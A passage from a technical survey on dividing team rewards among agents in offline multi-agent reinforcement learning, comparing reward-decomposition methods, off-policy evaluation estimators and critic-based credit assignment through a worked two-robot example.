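The error in the proof is in the step where the team reward is written as a weighted sum of features and the weights are found by ridge regression. Ridge regression gave a single answer even for the robots that always acted alike. If the features for each robot's reward are robot 1's lift, robot 2's lift and the two together, ridge regression with a small penalty gives each robot half of every team reward. The same log would therefore produce a split of 5 and 5 with this penalty and 10 and 0 with the other.

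One line of the proof may mean that an agent's reward can depend only on its own state and action variables. The credit would then be much better determined, as shown above, but the model could not represent the bonus.

### How well MACCA works in practice

The 2023 version reports tests on 12 logs from three particle simulations and 11 logs from four StarCraft battles. The logs came from random, partly trained and fully trained policies, or from the training process itself. MACCA improved the average result of all three learners on all 23 logs. The table shows some of the results. In its particle task, three agents must cover three landmarks. A score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches the expert.

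| Log | CQL, without and with MACCA | OMAR, without and with MACCA | ICQ, without and with MACCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, expert (score) | 33.6 and 85.4 | 44.7 and 111.7 | 45.0 and 90.4 |
| Landmarks, random (score) | 12.4 and 22.2 | 22.9 and 32.8 | 6.0 and 28.1 |
| StarCraft, five against six, expert (win rate) | 2% and 63% | 44% and 73% | 38% and 88% |
| StarCraft, five against six, medium (win rate) | 1% and 19% | 14% and 20% | 11% and 15% |

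MACCA also did better than SHAQ and SQDDPG, two Shapley-value methods that learn by interacting with the environment. On the expert log of the same StarCraft battle, CQL with MACCA won 63% of games, compared with 10% for CQL with SHAQ.

The particle tasks suit MACCA because they come with individual rewards. Wang and colleagues hid these and recorded only their sum, which guaranteed the assumption that individual rewards add up to the team reward. They also trained OMAR on the hidden rewards, and it scored 114.9 on the expert landmark log, barely above the 111.7 with MACCA's estimates. This compares the scores of trained teams and doesn't measure how close the estimated rewards were to the true ones.

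In the StarCraft battle above, OMAR's win rate fell from 44% to 38% when MACCA's masks let every variable affect every agent's reward. This was slightly worse than giving every agent the whole team reward.

On the landmark task, the final score was 69.0 with no penalty on the state masks, 111.7 with λ₁ = 0.007 and 59.2 with λ₁ = 0.5. Comparing these settings required running the trained teams in the simulator. Someone with only recorded data would have to choose λ₁ another way, and the error in predicting the team reward is a poor guide because very different splits can predict it equally well.

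### Allowing rewards that do not add up

Several of the same researchers later criticised the assumption that individual rewards sum to the team reward. In *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) call it potentially too restrictive and give the example of a medic whose support is essential to the attackers' success. They warn that methods that assume a sum cannot recover the individual rewards if the real relationship is more complicated.

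Zhang and colleagues' method, CAST, lets an agent's reward depend on the state and its own action, but not directly on its teammates' actions. A second function mixes the individual rewards into new amounts that add up to the team reward. The mixing must be invertible, so that each set of individual rewards leads to a different set of amounts. They state that the recorded data then determine each individual reward up to an invertible transformation, such as its logarithm.

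CAST can represent the robots' bonus, because the mixing function can add it when both robots lift. But an invertible mixture can assign the two lifts rewards of 4 and 6 or of 6 and 4, and both fit the data. A reward known only up to a transformation may still show whether lifting is better for robot 1 than waiting, provided the transformation doesn't reverse the order. That can be enough for training, but it doesn't show whether robot 1 contributed more than robot 2.

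### When the reward comes only at the end

Some logs record only one reward for a whole episode, so a model has to split it over time as well as among agents. With three agents and 25 steps, the model has to split the reward into 75 parts.

*STAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits the team reward using two attention modules. The first combines each agent's current data with its own past, using a mask that hides later steps. The second estimates Shapley values by simulating coalitions. It hides the data of every agent except i and the members of coalition C, and the network outputs v̂ᵢ(C, t), an estimate of what agent i adds to C at step t. The average of these estimates over a few randomly chosen coalitions is the agent's reward for that step. Training minimises the squared difference between the episode's return and the sum of these rewards over all agents and steps.

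However, STAS hides an agent's data from the network without removing the agent from the team. It outputs v̂ᵢ(C, t) directly instead of subtracting one team's value from another's, and no smaller team's score is available to check it. The training loss enforces the efficiency axiom but does not ensure that the agents' rewards are Shapley values. When both robots lift, robot 1 adds 2 alone and 6 beside robot 2, while robot 2 adds 4 alone and 8 beside robot 1, so their Shapley values are 4 and 6. If the network instead output 5 in all four cases, each robot would receive 5, and the rewards would still add up to 10.

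Chen and colleagues tested STAS on agents that kept collecting new episodes, not on a fixed log. In one task, two agents had to free each other from locked rooms in the right order to reach a treasure. Agents trained with STAS reached the treasure about 90% of the time after 30,000 episodes, while agents trained with SQDDPG reached it about 65% of the time much later in training.

Another test used a game where three predators chase prey, and compared each predator's credit with how close it was to the prey. The correlation was 0.36 for STAS, 0.27 for SQDDPG and −0.16 for QMIX. Closeness is only a rough guide to contribution, since a predator further away can help by blocking an escape route.

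Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) improved on STAS as a training method in *TAR²*. They note that STAS isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policies and that its predicted rewards are unbounded, which can make training unstable. Their method gives every agent and step a positive fraction of the episode's return, with the fractions adding up to 1. It also uses the final outcome to assign credit to earlier actions. It outperformed STAS in three football tasks and three StarCraft-like battles, while an equal split over agents and steps stopped improving early.

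Positive fractions measure contribution poorly, because an agent that obstructs a winning team still gets positive credit. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that their rewards leave the best policies unchanged, using a result about rewards built from differences in a potential function. That result holds for any potential function, so it doesn't show that any particular split is correct.

Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Reward*, argue that a model trained only to fit the final reward may not divide it well. They ask a language model to write code that calculates several aspects of performance from the state and action, then train a network to turn these into rewards that add up to the episode's return. This uses knowledge from outside the log to narrow the possible splits, so the credit depends on whether the language model chose the right aspects. On some tasks, agents trained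 on the estimated rewards did better than agents trained on the true step-by-step rewards.

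## Evaluating joint actions that nobody took

A robot's average difference reward compares the team that produced the log with a team in which that robot always waits and its teammate behaves as before. The analyst can calculate the logged team's average reward directly from the log. But the team with the waiting robot may never have run, so the analyst has to estimate its average reward from data recorded under a different policy, a task called off-policy evaluation.

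Estimating any marginal contribution requires evaluating joint policies. For a Shapley value, we can define v(C) as the value of a joint policy in which the members of coalition C act as they did in the log and all other agents take a default action. The difficulty of evaluating this policy depends mainly on how many agents' behavior it changes.

### Reweighting the log

Importance sampling gives more weight to the rows that the new policy would have produced more often. With N rows, the estimate is

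V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ w × r, where w = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

Here π is the policy under evaluation, μ is the logging policy and w is the importance weight.

Suppose each robot decided by coin flip, so each joint action fills a quarter of the log and the average reward is 4. To estimate the team's value if robot 1 always waited and robot 2 still flipped its coin, we give rows in which robot 1 lifted a weight of 0 and rows in which it waited a weight of 1 ÷ ½ = 2. The weighted rewards average (0 + 0 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 0)/4 = 2, so robot 1's average difference reward is 4 − 2 = 2.

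The probabilities of Robot 2's coin flips cancel out of the weights. The agents choose independently given what they observe, so the weight w is a product of one ratio per agent, and that ratio is 1 for any agent whose policy stays the same.

The estimate is right on average because a joint action appears in the log with probability μ(a) and gets the weight π(a)/μ(a), and the product of the two is π(a). This works only if μ(a) is above zero wherever π(a) is. Saito, Ren and Joachims (2023) call this condition common support in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling*. If the robots always acted alike, the log would have no row in which robot 1 waits while robot 2 lifts. The estimate would then be 0 instead of 2, with no warning that data was missing.

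The log must also record anything that influenced both the actions and the reward, such as whether a shift was hard or easy in the earlier example. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2022) make this assumption in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets*. It holds for their data from a ride-hailing company because the data come from randomised experiments.

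If the logging probabilities are unknown, the analyst has to estimate them, which can introduce bias, as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes. Yet estimated probabilities can work better than the true ones. Suppose robot 1 waited in 220 of 400 rows instead of the expected 200, with an average reward of 2 in those rows. The true probability of one half gives an estimate of 2 × 2 × 220/400 = 2.2, while the observed frequency of 0.55 gives exactly 2 because it corrects for the 20 extra rows. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) reports lower errors with estimated probabilities in experiments, and proves that they give lower variance in large samples if the model of the logging policy has the right form.

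For an episode with several steps, the basic estimator multiplies the whole return by the product of the ratios for every step. The per-step form uses the fact that an action cannot affect an earlier reward, so the reward at step t needs only the ratios up to that step:

V̂(π) = average over episodes of Σ γᵗ × (w₀ × w₁ × … × wₜ) × rₜ

Another common version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. It has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, but its variance is usually much lower.

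### Fitting a model and correcting it

The alternative to reweighting is to fit a model q̂ of the reward and average its predictions for the actions that π would take. This doesn't require the logging policy's probabilities, but the predictions have to be accurate for those actions. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out that when there are many actions and the log is sparse, the model's reward estimates for rarely seen actions are poor.

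The earlier additive model, fitted to the coin-flip log, predicts 5 instead of 4 when robot 1 waits and robot 2 lifts, and a longer log would not correct the error.

For tasks with several steps, fitted Q evaluation repeats a regression. It starts from any function f₀ and fits each new function fₖ to the targets

r + γ × (average of fₖ₋₁(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that π would take in the next state s′)

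Each round adds rewards from one step further ahead. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that a family of functions may be inadequate even if it contains the true values. The usual guarantee also requires the family to represent the targets in every round.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted rows to correct it:

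V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ [ q̂(s, π) + w × (r − q̂(s, a)) ]

where q̂(s, π) is the model's average prediction for the actions π would take. To evaluate robot 1 waiting while robot 2 lifts, the additive model starts at 5. A quarter of the rows show that joint action, each with a weight of 4 and an error of 4 − 5 = −1. The correction averages ¼ × 4 × (−1) = −1, which gives the correct value of 4. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero and the estimate would still have been correct.

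Importance sampling alone also gives 4 on average, but with more variance. Its terms are 16 for a quarter of the rows and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 48, compared with 3 for the doubly robust terms. If the rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 3, the noise adds ¼ × 4² × 9 = 36 to both variances, for totals of 84 and 39. A good model removes the variance due to predictable differences between actions, but the weights still magnify the noise, as the variance formula given by Saito and colleagues also shows.

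| Estimator | What makes it unbiased | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Correct logging probabilities and coverage of whole episodes | Very high variance when the policies differ |
| Per-step importance sampling | Correct logging probabilities and coverage up to each reward | High variance for later rewards |
| Fitted model | Correct predictions for the policy's actions | Errors that more data may not remove |
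| Doubly robust | Either correct logging probabilities with coverage, or a correct model | Weights still magnify noise |

Analysts often report several estimators together. For example, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) evaluates each treatment policy with a simulated model of patients, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator. Agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because the doubly robust estimate is built from two of the others.

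### The cost of changing several agents

Suppose five agents, each with five actions, choose uniformly at random and produce a log of 10,000 one-step records. If we change k agents to specified actions and let the others behave as logged, we can use only the rows in which all k agents happened to take those actions. With K actions per agent, those rows make up 1/Kᵏ of the log.

Trained agents rarely choose all actions equally often, and a good agent may seldom take a default action such as waiting. The table's last column is for agents that each take the default action 5% of the time.

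| Agents changed | Usable rows, uniform logging | Usable rows, default action taken 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 400 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.003 |

*Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the same problem in terms of variance, which grows exponentially with the number of agents when all their policies change. Shi and colleagues encountered it with only eight agents, each a city district where the company could run a promotion or not.

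The number of matching rows also depends on which version of the difference reward is being estimated. The difference reward for one particular joint action fixes the four teammates' actions as well as the agent's own, so about 3 rows match. The average difference reward only requires the teammates to behave as they usually do, so about 2,000 rows match.

Shapley values take much more data to estimate than average difference rewards, because the coalitions in the formula leave out half the team on average. If we count only random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the standard error under uniform logging is 0.06 for an agent's average difference reward and 0.39 for its Shapley value. Estimating the Shapley value as precisely as the average difference reward would take about 42 times as many rows.

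Most of the extra error comes from the smallest coalitions. About 93% of the Shapley estimate's variance comes from the 16 or so rows in which all four teammates took their default actions. An analyst who already knows that an idle team earns nothing can set v(∅) to 0 instead of estimating it, which reduces the standard error from 42 to about 11.

An analyst who only wants to know what the team would lose without one agent can avoid this problem by estimating the average difference reward directly.

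### The cost of a long episode

Estimating the effect of removing even one agent from a ten-step task takes a lot of data. If the agent chose uniformly at random among five actions, the probability that it took the default action at every step is 1/5¹⁰, or about one in 9.8 million. A log of 10,000 episodes would almost certainly not contain such an episode.

The per-step estimator helps with early rewards. About 2,000 episodes match for the reward at the first step, 400 at the second, 80 at the third, 16 at the fourth, 3 at the fifth and practically none after that.

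Estimating the effect of changing a single action requires far less data. If the agent takes the default action at one step and then returns to its logged policy, the weight contains only one ratio and about 2,000 episodes are usable. A log may therefore be enough to estimate how much one decision contributed at a given step, but not what would have happened if the agent had been idle throughout.

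Jiang and Xie call this exponential growth the curse of horizon, and give an example where it is clearly unnecessary. If a task has one state that never changes, all steps are alike. Our log of 10,000 ten-step episodes then contains 100,000 interchangeable steps, of which about 20,000 show the agent's default action. Importance sampling still uses only whole matching sequences, while fitted Q evaluation combines all the steps that share a state.

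To evaluate joint actions that nobody took, fitted Q evaluation needs a log that records the state, or enough history to replace it. Importance sampling can use each agent's own observations, provided they include everything the agent's choice depended on.

Fitted Q evaluation also needs data from the states that the changed team would reach. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), evaluating a policy requires coverage of only the states and actions that policy reaches, while finding the best policy requires more. But with one robot idle, crates might pile up in aisles that the logged team always kept clear, and a model's predictions for those aisles would be guesses. Credit from learned critics has the same problem.

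### Assuming that effects add up

Several estimators avoid needing exponentially more data as the team grows by assuming that the reward is a sum of separate effects. Some come from web search, where a results page has several slots and the log contains one score for the whole page, much like a team reward. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) assumes that this score is a sum of unseen contributions, one per slot. A contribution can depend on the user and the query, but not on what is in the other slots.

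Their pseudoinverse estimator takes a simple form when the logging policy fills each slot independently. In terms of n agents, it replaces the product of the agents' ratios with a sum:

w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) − n + 1

A row can then contribute even if only some agents took the actions being evaluated. When all five agents change under uniform logging, the average squared weight falls from 5⁵ = 3,125 to 1 + 5 × 4 = 21. The log of 10,000 rows is equivalent to about 476 matching rows, compared with 3 for importance sampling.

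When only one agent changes, the other ratios are all 1 and the formula reduces to w₁, the ordinary importance weight. The additive assumption therefore neither helps nor harms estimates of average difference rewards, and matters only when several agents change.

The two-robot example shows the resulting error. To evaluate robot 1 waiting while robot 2 lifts, each logged joint action gets a weight of 3 if both robots' actions match, 1 if only one does, and −1 if neither does. If the logged actions were chosen by coin flips, the estimate is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 − 1 × 2)/4 = 5 instead of 4, the same wrong answer the additive model gives. The estimate for both robots waiting is −1 instead of 0.

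These errors carry over to Shapley values. If "present" means flipping a coin and "absent" means waiting, the true Shapley values are 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to the team's average reward of 4. The pseudoinverse estimates give 2 and 3, which are the average difference rewards. Shapley values estimated this way would match the average difference rewards for any team, because an agent whose effect just adds to the others' makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition. Assuming additivity makes Shapley values easier to estimate, but it ignores the interactions that distinguish them from difference rewards.

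Swaminathan and colleagues tested the pseudoinverse estimator in 40 conditions built from public search data, and it beat importance sampling in all of them. Fitted models were sometimes better, especially with little data. The researchers also used 22,000 records from a real search engine to test the estimator on two measures of user satisfaction that violate the additive assumption. It had lower errors than importance sampling throughout, and lower errors than a fitted model once there was a moderate amount of data. These tests measured the error in estimates of a policy's total value, not of individual slots' contributions.

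*Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, by Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), applies additivity to long-run value. A doctor's action may combine several treatments, just as a joint action combines several agents' choices. Tang and colleagues write the value as

Q(s, a) = q₁(s, a₁) + q₂(s, a₂) + … + qₙ(s, aₙ)

where each term can depend on the full state but on only one treatment. Five treatments with five levels each require 21 numbers per state instead of 3,125.

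Tang and colleagues prove that this form is exact if the task behaves like several separate tasks running in parallel, their rewards add up, and the policy chooses each treatment using only that treatment's part of the state. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2025) have since used causal inference to study when such decompositions are unbiased.

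In a simulator of sepsis patients with three treatments, two of the treatments affected blood pressure, so the additive form wasn't exact. With fewer than 5,000 episodes of randomly chosen treatments, the additive form still led to better policies than a model with a separate value for every combination of treatments. With enough data, the model with separate values did better, because more data reduces variance but doesn't remove the additive form's bias.

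A biased model can still identify the best action. The additive model of the two robots predicts rewards of 9, 5, 3 and −1 where the true rewards are 10, 4, 2 and 0, but it still ranks all four joint actions correctly. Tang and colleagues find that this is common when the joint effect reinforces the separate ones. Such a model may be good enough for choosing treatments, and *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) uses one to handle 1,870 combinations of ventilator settings. However, when the model is used to measure contribution, errors in its predicted values lead to errors in the credit each agent receives.

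Rebello, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Off-Policy Evaluation*, go further and give each part of the action its own importance-sampling estimate:

V̂(π) = Σ over parts d of [ average over episodes of Σ γᵗ × wᵈ × rᵈₜ ]

The weight wᵈ is the product of only part d's ratios over the steps. Under conditions like Tang and colleagues', the estimate is unbiased. Its variance is no higher than that of ordinary importance sampling if, in addition, one part's weights are unrelated to another part's weights and rewards, and the parts' rewards don't tend to move in opposite directions. In two small simulated tasks, the variance was lower, but adding a joint effect to one of them made the bias grow quickly.

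This estimator is of little use for dividing a team reward because it requires the separate rewards rᵈ as input, and an analyst who had those would already have much of the answer. Estimating these rewards with a model that splits the team reward would carry that model's ambiguity into the evaluation.

### Keeping some of the interactions

As a compromise between treating every joint action separately and assuming that effects add up, Rebello and colleagues suggest grouping the parts that interact and treating each group as a single part. If two of five agents interact, changing the pair introduces a factor of 25, but the other three remain separate.

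Shi and colleagues assume that a district's outcome depends on its own promotion and on an average over its neighbours, since a promotion draws drivers from nearby. They combine this assumption with a doubly robust estimator and propose a statistical test of it. But their data include a separate outcome for each district, which a single team reward doesn't provide.

Saito and colleagues group similar actions into clusters. Their estimator uses importance weights to choose between clusters and a fitted model for differences within a cluster. The model can be wrong about the overall level of reward, as long as it correctly predicts the differences between actions in the same cluster.

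For the robots, we could put the two joint actions in which exactly one robot lifts into one cluster. The additive model predicts 3 and 5 for them instead of 2 and 4, so both predictions are 1 too high, but the difference between them is correct. To evaluate robot 1 waiting while robot 2 lifts, the estimator starts with the model's prediction of 5. Half the rows belong to the cluster, and each of those has a weight of 2 and an error of −1, so the correction is −1 and the estimate is 4. This uses twice as many rows as ordinary importance sampling without assuming that the robots have no joint bonus.

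Choosing the clusters is difficult because it depends on an assumption about how agents affect one another. That assumption is well founded if the warehouse's design implies that only neighbouring robots can interact, but much harder to defend if the only reason for it is a shortage of data.

### What would have happened in this episode

All the estimators so far give averages over many episodes, but someone assigning blame may want to know whether one delivery would have failed if robot 1 had waited. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that researchers use "counterfactual" for questions about averages and about single episodes. Those about single episodes require much stronger assumptions.

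Suppose a delivery succeeds half the time when robot 1 lifts and half the time when it waits, depending on a hidden condition of the floor. Two explanations fit these rates:

| | Floor in condition A | Floor in condition B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | Succeeds | Fails | 50% |
| Robot 1 waits, if its action never matters | Succeeds | Fails | 50% |
| Robot 1 waits, if its action always matters | Fails | Succeeds | 50% |

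The average effect of lifting is zero under both explanations. But if robot 1 lifted and the delivery succeeded, waiting would have made no difference under one explanation and caused a failure under the other. Even a perfect experiment couldn't tell them apart, because each episode shows the result of only one action. *Joint MDPs and Reinforcement Learning in Coupled-Dynamics Environments* (Kaya, Ghasemi and Hashemi, 2026) uses a similar example to show that the standard model of a task doesn't specify how the outcomes of different actions are related.

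*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that the problem also arises with more than two outcomes. In its example, one action leads to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an alternative action leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The example uses two models of the process. Each draws a hidden number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into one interval per outcome, but the two models order the intervals differently.

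Suppose the first action led to outcome 2, so the hidden number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number gives outcome 3 under the alternative action. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4. Both models give the same value for every probability that data could reveal.

Success rates can still limit the possible answers. Suppose deliveries succeed 90% of the time when robot 1 lifts and 30% when it waits, with nothing else influencing its choice. The share of deliveries that would succeed with a lift and fail without one must be at least 90% − 30% = 60%, and it can't exceed 70%, the share that fail when robot 1 waits. Dividing both bounds by 90% shows that between 67% and 78% of the successes with a lift depended on it. With the earlier rates of 50% and 50%, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 100%.

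Getting a single number requires an assumption that data can't test. When the outcome is either success or failure, a common assumption is monotonicity, which means that switching to an action with a higher success rate never turns a success into a failure. It gives 67% in this example. Oberst and Sontag extend the idea to several outcomes. Under their condition, changing the action can't replace the observed outcome with another unless the other has become more likely relative to the observed one. This rules out the switch from outcome 2 to outcome 3 above, because outcome 3 became less likely while the probability of outcome 2 didn't change.

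They propose using the resulting predictions to find episodes for experts to review, such as those of patients who died but might have lived under a different treatment policy. This is sensible because experts can use information missing from the log. Averaging the predictions over all episodes gives the ordinary average effect, so the additional assumption affects only how the model distributes that effect among episodes.

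Recent research has made more progress by comparing actions under the same random events. Kaya and colleagues assume a simulator that can return the outcomes of several actions under the same events, but someone with only a log doesn't have one. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train counterfactual world models, which predict how a recorded episode would have changed under another action. One version learns from pairs of episodes with the same random events. Another needs only ordinary data. It trains a model that turns random noise into the next state, finds the noise that would have produced the recorded next state, and reuses that noise with the new action.

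Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same task. They show that any of those models gives a correct average learning signal, which is enough for training. But models that fit equally well could give different answers about blame for the same episode.

An analyst can better estimate what another action would have achieved in a particular episode if the log records the random events. For example, if a warehouse logs its orders and the robots' actions don't affect which orders arrive, the analyst can hold the orders fixed. The analyst then needs untestable assumptions only for the randomness that nobody recorded, such as whether a crate slipped.

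## Computing credit from a learned critic

Fitted Q evaluation produces a function Q(s, a), called a critic, that predicts the team's return for any joint action. Many methods first train a critic on states, joint actions and rewards. They then compute credit by comparing its prediction for the joint action the team took with its prediction after changing one or more agents' actions.

For the two robots, a critic trained on coin-flip actions would learn the values 10, 2, 4 and 0. When both lift, robot 1's difference reward is Q(lift, lift) − Q(wait, lift) = 10 − 4 = 6. This calculation doesn't require a simulator or importance weights, and the same critic can also be used to compute counterfactual advantages or Shapley values. But a larger team's log contains only a small fraction of the possible joint actions. The critic must extrapolate to the rest, and any errors in those predictions carry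 over to the credit.

### Changing one agent's action

Foerster and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already estimated difference rewards with learned functions. Their own algorithm, COMA, which they presented at a conference in 2018, uses the counterfactual advantage instead. It repeats five steps:

1. The team plays some episodes with its current policies.
2. A single critic, shared by all the agents, learns to predict the return from these episodes.
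3. For each agent at each step, the critic takes the state and the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for every action the agent could have taken.
4. COMA uses these values to calculate the counterfactual advantage of the action that the agent took.
5. Each agent's policy shifts towards actions with a positive advantage.

The third step keeps the computation small. If five agents have five actions each, a network with one output per joint action would need 3,125 outputs, while COMA's critic needs only five. Computing credit takes one pass through the critic per agent, and these passes can run in parallel.

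Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four StarCraft battles, with 35 training runs per method. The most informative comparison is with a version that also had a critic for joint actions but used the average value of the state as its baseline, which does not hold the teammates' actions fixed. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of games, and the other version won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%.

COMA's critic uses the true state, but the agents act on what they have observed. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls this incorrect. Two episodes can reach the same state with the agents knowing different things. For example, robot 2 may have noticed a crate behind it in one episode but not in the other, so it will act differently next and the expected return will differ. A critic that takes only the state as input can at best learn the average of the two cases.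 If the log contains the agents' histories, the analyst can add them to the critic's input.

### Representing absent agents

Computing Shapley values requires the value of teams with several agents missing, but a critic's input has a slot for every agent's action, so the absent agents' slots have to be filled with something.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) fill those slots with zeros in *Shapley Q-value*. Their algorithm, SQDDPG, uses a network that takes the state and a coalition's actions and directly outputs what agent i adds to that coalition. Agent i's credit is the average output over M coalitions. Each coalition is drawn by putting the agents in random order and taking those that come before i. SQDDPG uses this credit to train separate policies, whereas the related algorithm SHAQ chooses actions from the learned values, as Wang explains.

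In most of their tests, M was 1. In a task with three agents and three targets, larger samples made learning faster, but a single coalition eventually gave nearly the same performance. However, a single coalition gives a poor estimate of an agent's contribution. When both robots lift, a single correct sample for robot 1 is either 2 or 6, but its Shapley value is 4.

The training loss compares only the sum of the agents' credits with the team's return, so it has the same weakness as STAS. To check the credit, Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between each predator's credit and its closeness to the prey over 1,000 recorded steps. It was 0.32 for SQDDPG and 0.13 for COMA. In the hardest version of a simulation of cars crossing junctions, SQDDPG avoided collisions in 87.0% of episodes and COMA in 85.3%.

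Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead train an ordinary critic on the whole team's reward and compute marginal contributions by subtracting its predictions. At every step, they sample five coalitions per agent and run the critic on each coalition with and without that agent's action. They keep an absent agent's observation but replace its action with a vector of zeros.

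Li and colleagues tested the method on six StarCraft battles. In a battle between two armies of eight units, it won 90% of games, compared with 80% for the next best method, 3% for COMA and 1% for SQDDPG. In a harder battle against nine units, it won 20%, and no other method won more than 5%. But in a battle where each side also had one very powerful unit, it won 60% of games, while QMIX won 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that attacking the powerful unit first mattered more there than cooperation.

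The zeros create a problem that high win rates can hide. Suppose the critic receives "lift" as (1, 0) and "wait" as (0, 1), so that (0, 0) stands for an absent robot. Robot 2 is lifting, and the critic predicts b + u for a lift by robot 1 and b + w for a wait. Both of these critics fit the log perfectly:

| | b | u | w | Robot 1 lifts | Robot 1 waits | Robot 1 "absent" | Robot 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
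| First critic | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Second critic | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

No row of the log contains (0, 0), so more data would not help to choose between them. When actions are continuous, zeros may stand for a real action, such as applying no force to a motor, but a coasting robot is still present. Representing absence by an action that the agents do take, such as waiting, is safer if the log includes that action often enough.

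Ding and colleagues use their mixture of equal shares and Shapley values in an algorithm called HIS. Like SQDDPG, HIS estimates an agent's marginal contribution to a coalition from the state and the members' actions, then averages the estimates over M sampled coalitions, where M is a hyperparameter. It then trains each agent to repeat the recorded actions that were assigned high credit.

Ding and colleagues train the critic directly on the team reward and argue that this lets it evaluate different coalitions. But every recorded reward comes from the full team, so the critic's predictions for smaller teams are never tested in training. HIS achieved the best returns on all 21 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics. On three of the tasks, Ding and colleagues also tried using only the shared reward or only the Shapley credit, and both versions did worse. These results support combining the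 two for training, but they did not compare the estimated credit with known contributions.

### Revealing actions one at a time

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, use a critic to improve teams of such models from recorded attempts. They put the agents in a fixed order, such as left arm then right arm, and give the critic one more action at a time. An agent's advantage is the change in the predicted return when the critic receives its action:

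Aₘ = Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ) − Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

When some agents' actions are missing, Q is the average return over what those agents usually do. When the advantages are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the full joint action is than the team's average.

If the robots flip coins, their average reward is 4. The table shows the predictions when both happen to lift.

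| Order | No actions known | First action known | Both known | Robot 1's advantage | Robot 2's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, then robot 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Robot 2, then robot 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The advantages add up to 6 in both orders, but each robot gets 1 more when it comes last. The last agent's advantage equals its counterfactual advantage in COMA, because all its teammates' actions are already fixed. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 and 3.5, which are the Shapley values for a game in which the members of a coalition take their recorded actions and everyone else flips a coin again. For ten agents, using a single order requires 11 predictions instead of 1,024, but the credit then depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

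Xu and colleagues avoid the problem with zeros by training one critic to predict the recorded return from the state and the first m actions, for every m from zero to the number of agents. Every row of the log therefore provides a training example of each incomplete list of actions that the critic will later evaluate.

However, the predictions separate the agents' effects only if the agents choose independently in a given state. If the robots always act alike, their average reward is 5, and knowing that robot 1 lifted raises the prediction to 10. Robot 1 then gets an advantage of 5 and robot 2 gets 0, or the reverse if robot 2 is considered first. This can also happen, to a lesser degree, when a log combines several policies, such as human demonstrations and the robots' own attempts.

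Xu and colleagues keep an agent's action at a given step only if its advantage is above a threshold, set so that about 5% of the data remains. They add all the human demonstrations collected for starting positions in which the robots had never succeeded, then train each model to imitate the selected actions. One arm's good actions can therefore be kept from an attempt that the other arm ruined. In one recorded failure, the left arm missed the handle of an object, and the critic gave it a lower advantage than the right arm.

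On eight simulated tasks with two to four robot arms, this stage raised the average success rate by 8.1 percentage points over models trained only to imitate demonstrations. On three tasks with two real robots, the gain was 34 points. Further training with new attempts added 11.6 points in simulation and 10 on the real robots.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the credit. On four harder simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 42.8% to 56.0%, but only to 50.3% without the extra human demonstrations. Xu and colleagues did not compare their filter with one that keeps or discards all the arms' actions together, based on the joint advantage. That comparison would show whether dividing the credit among the arms helped.

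### Errors that a fixed log does not correct

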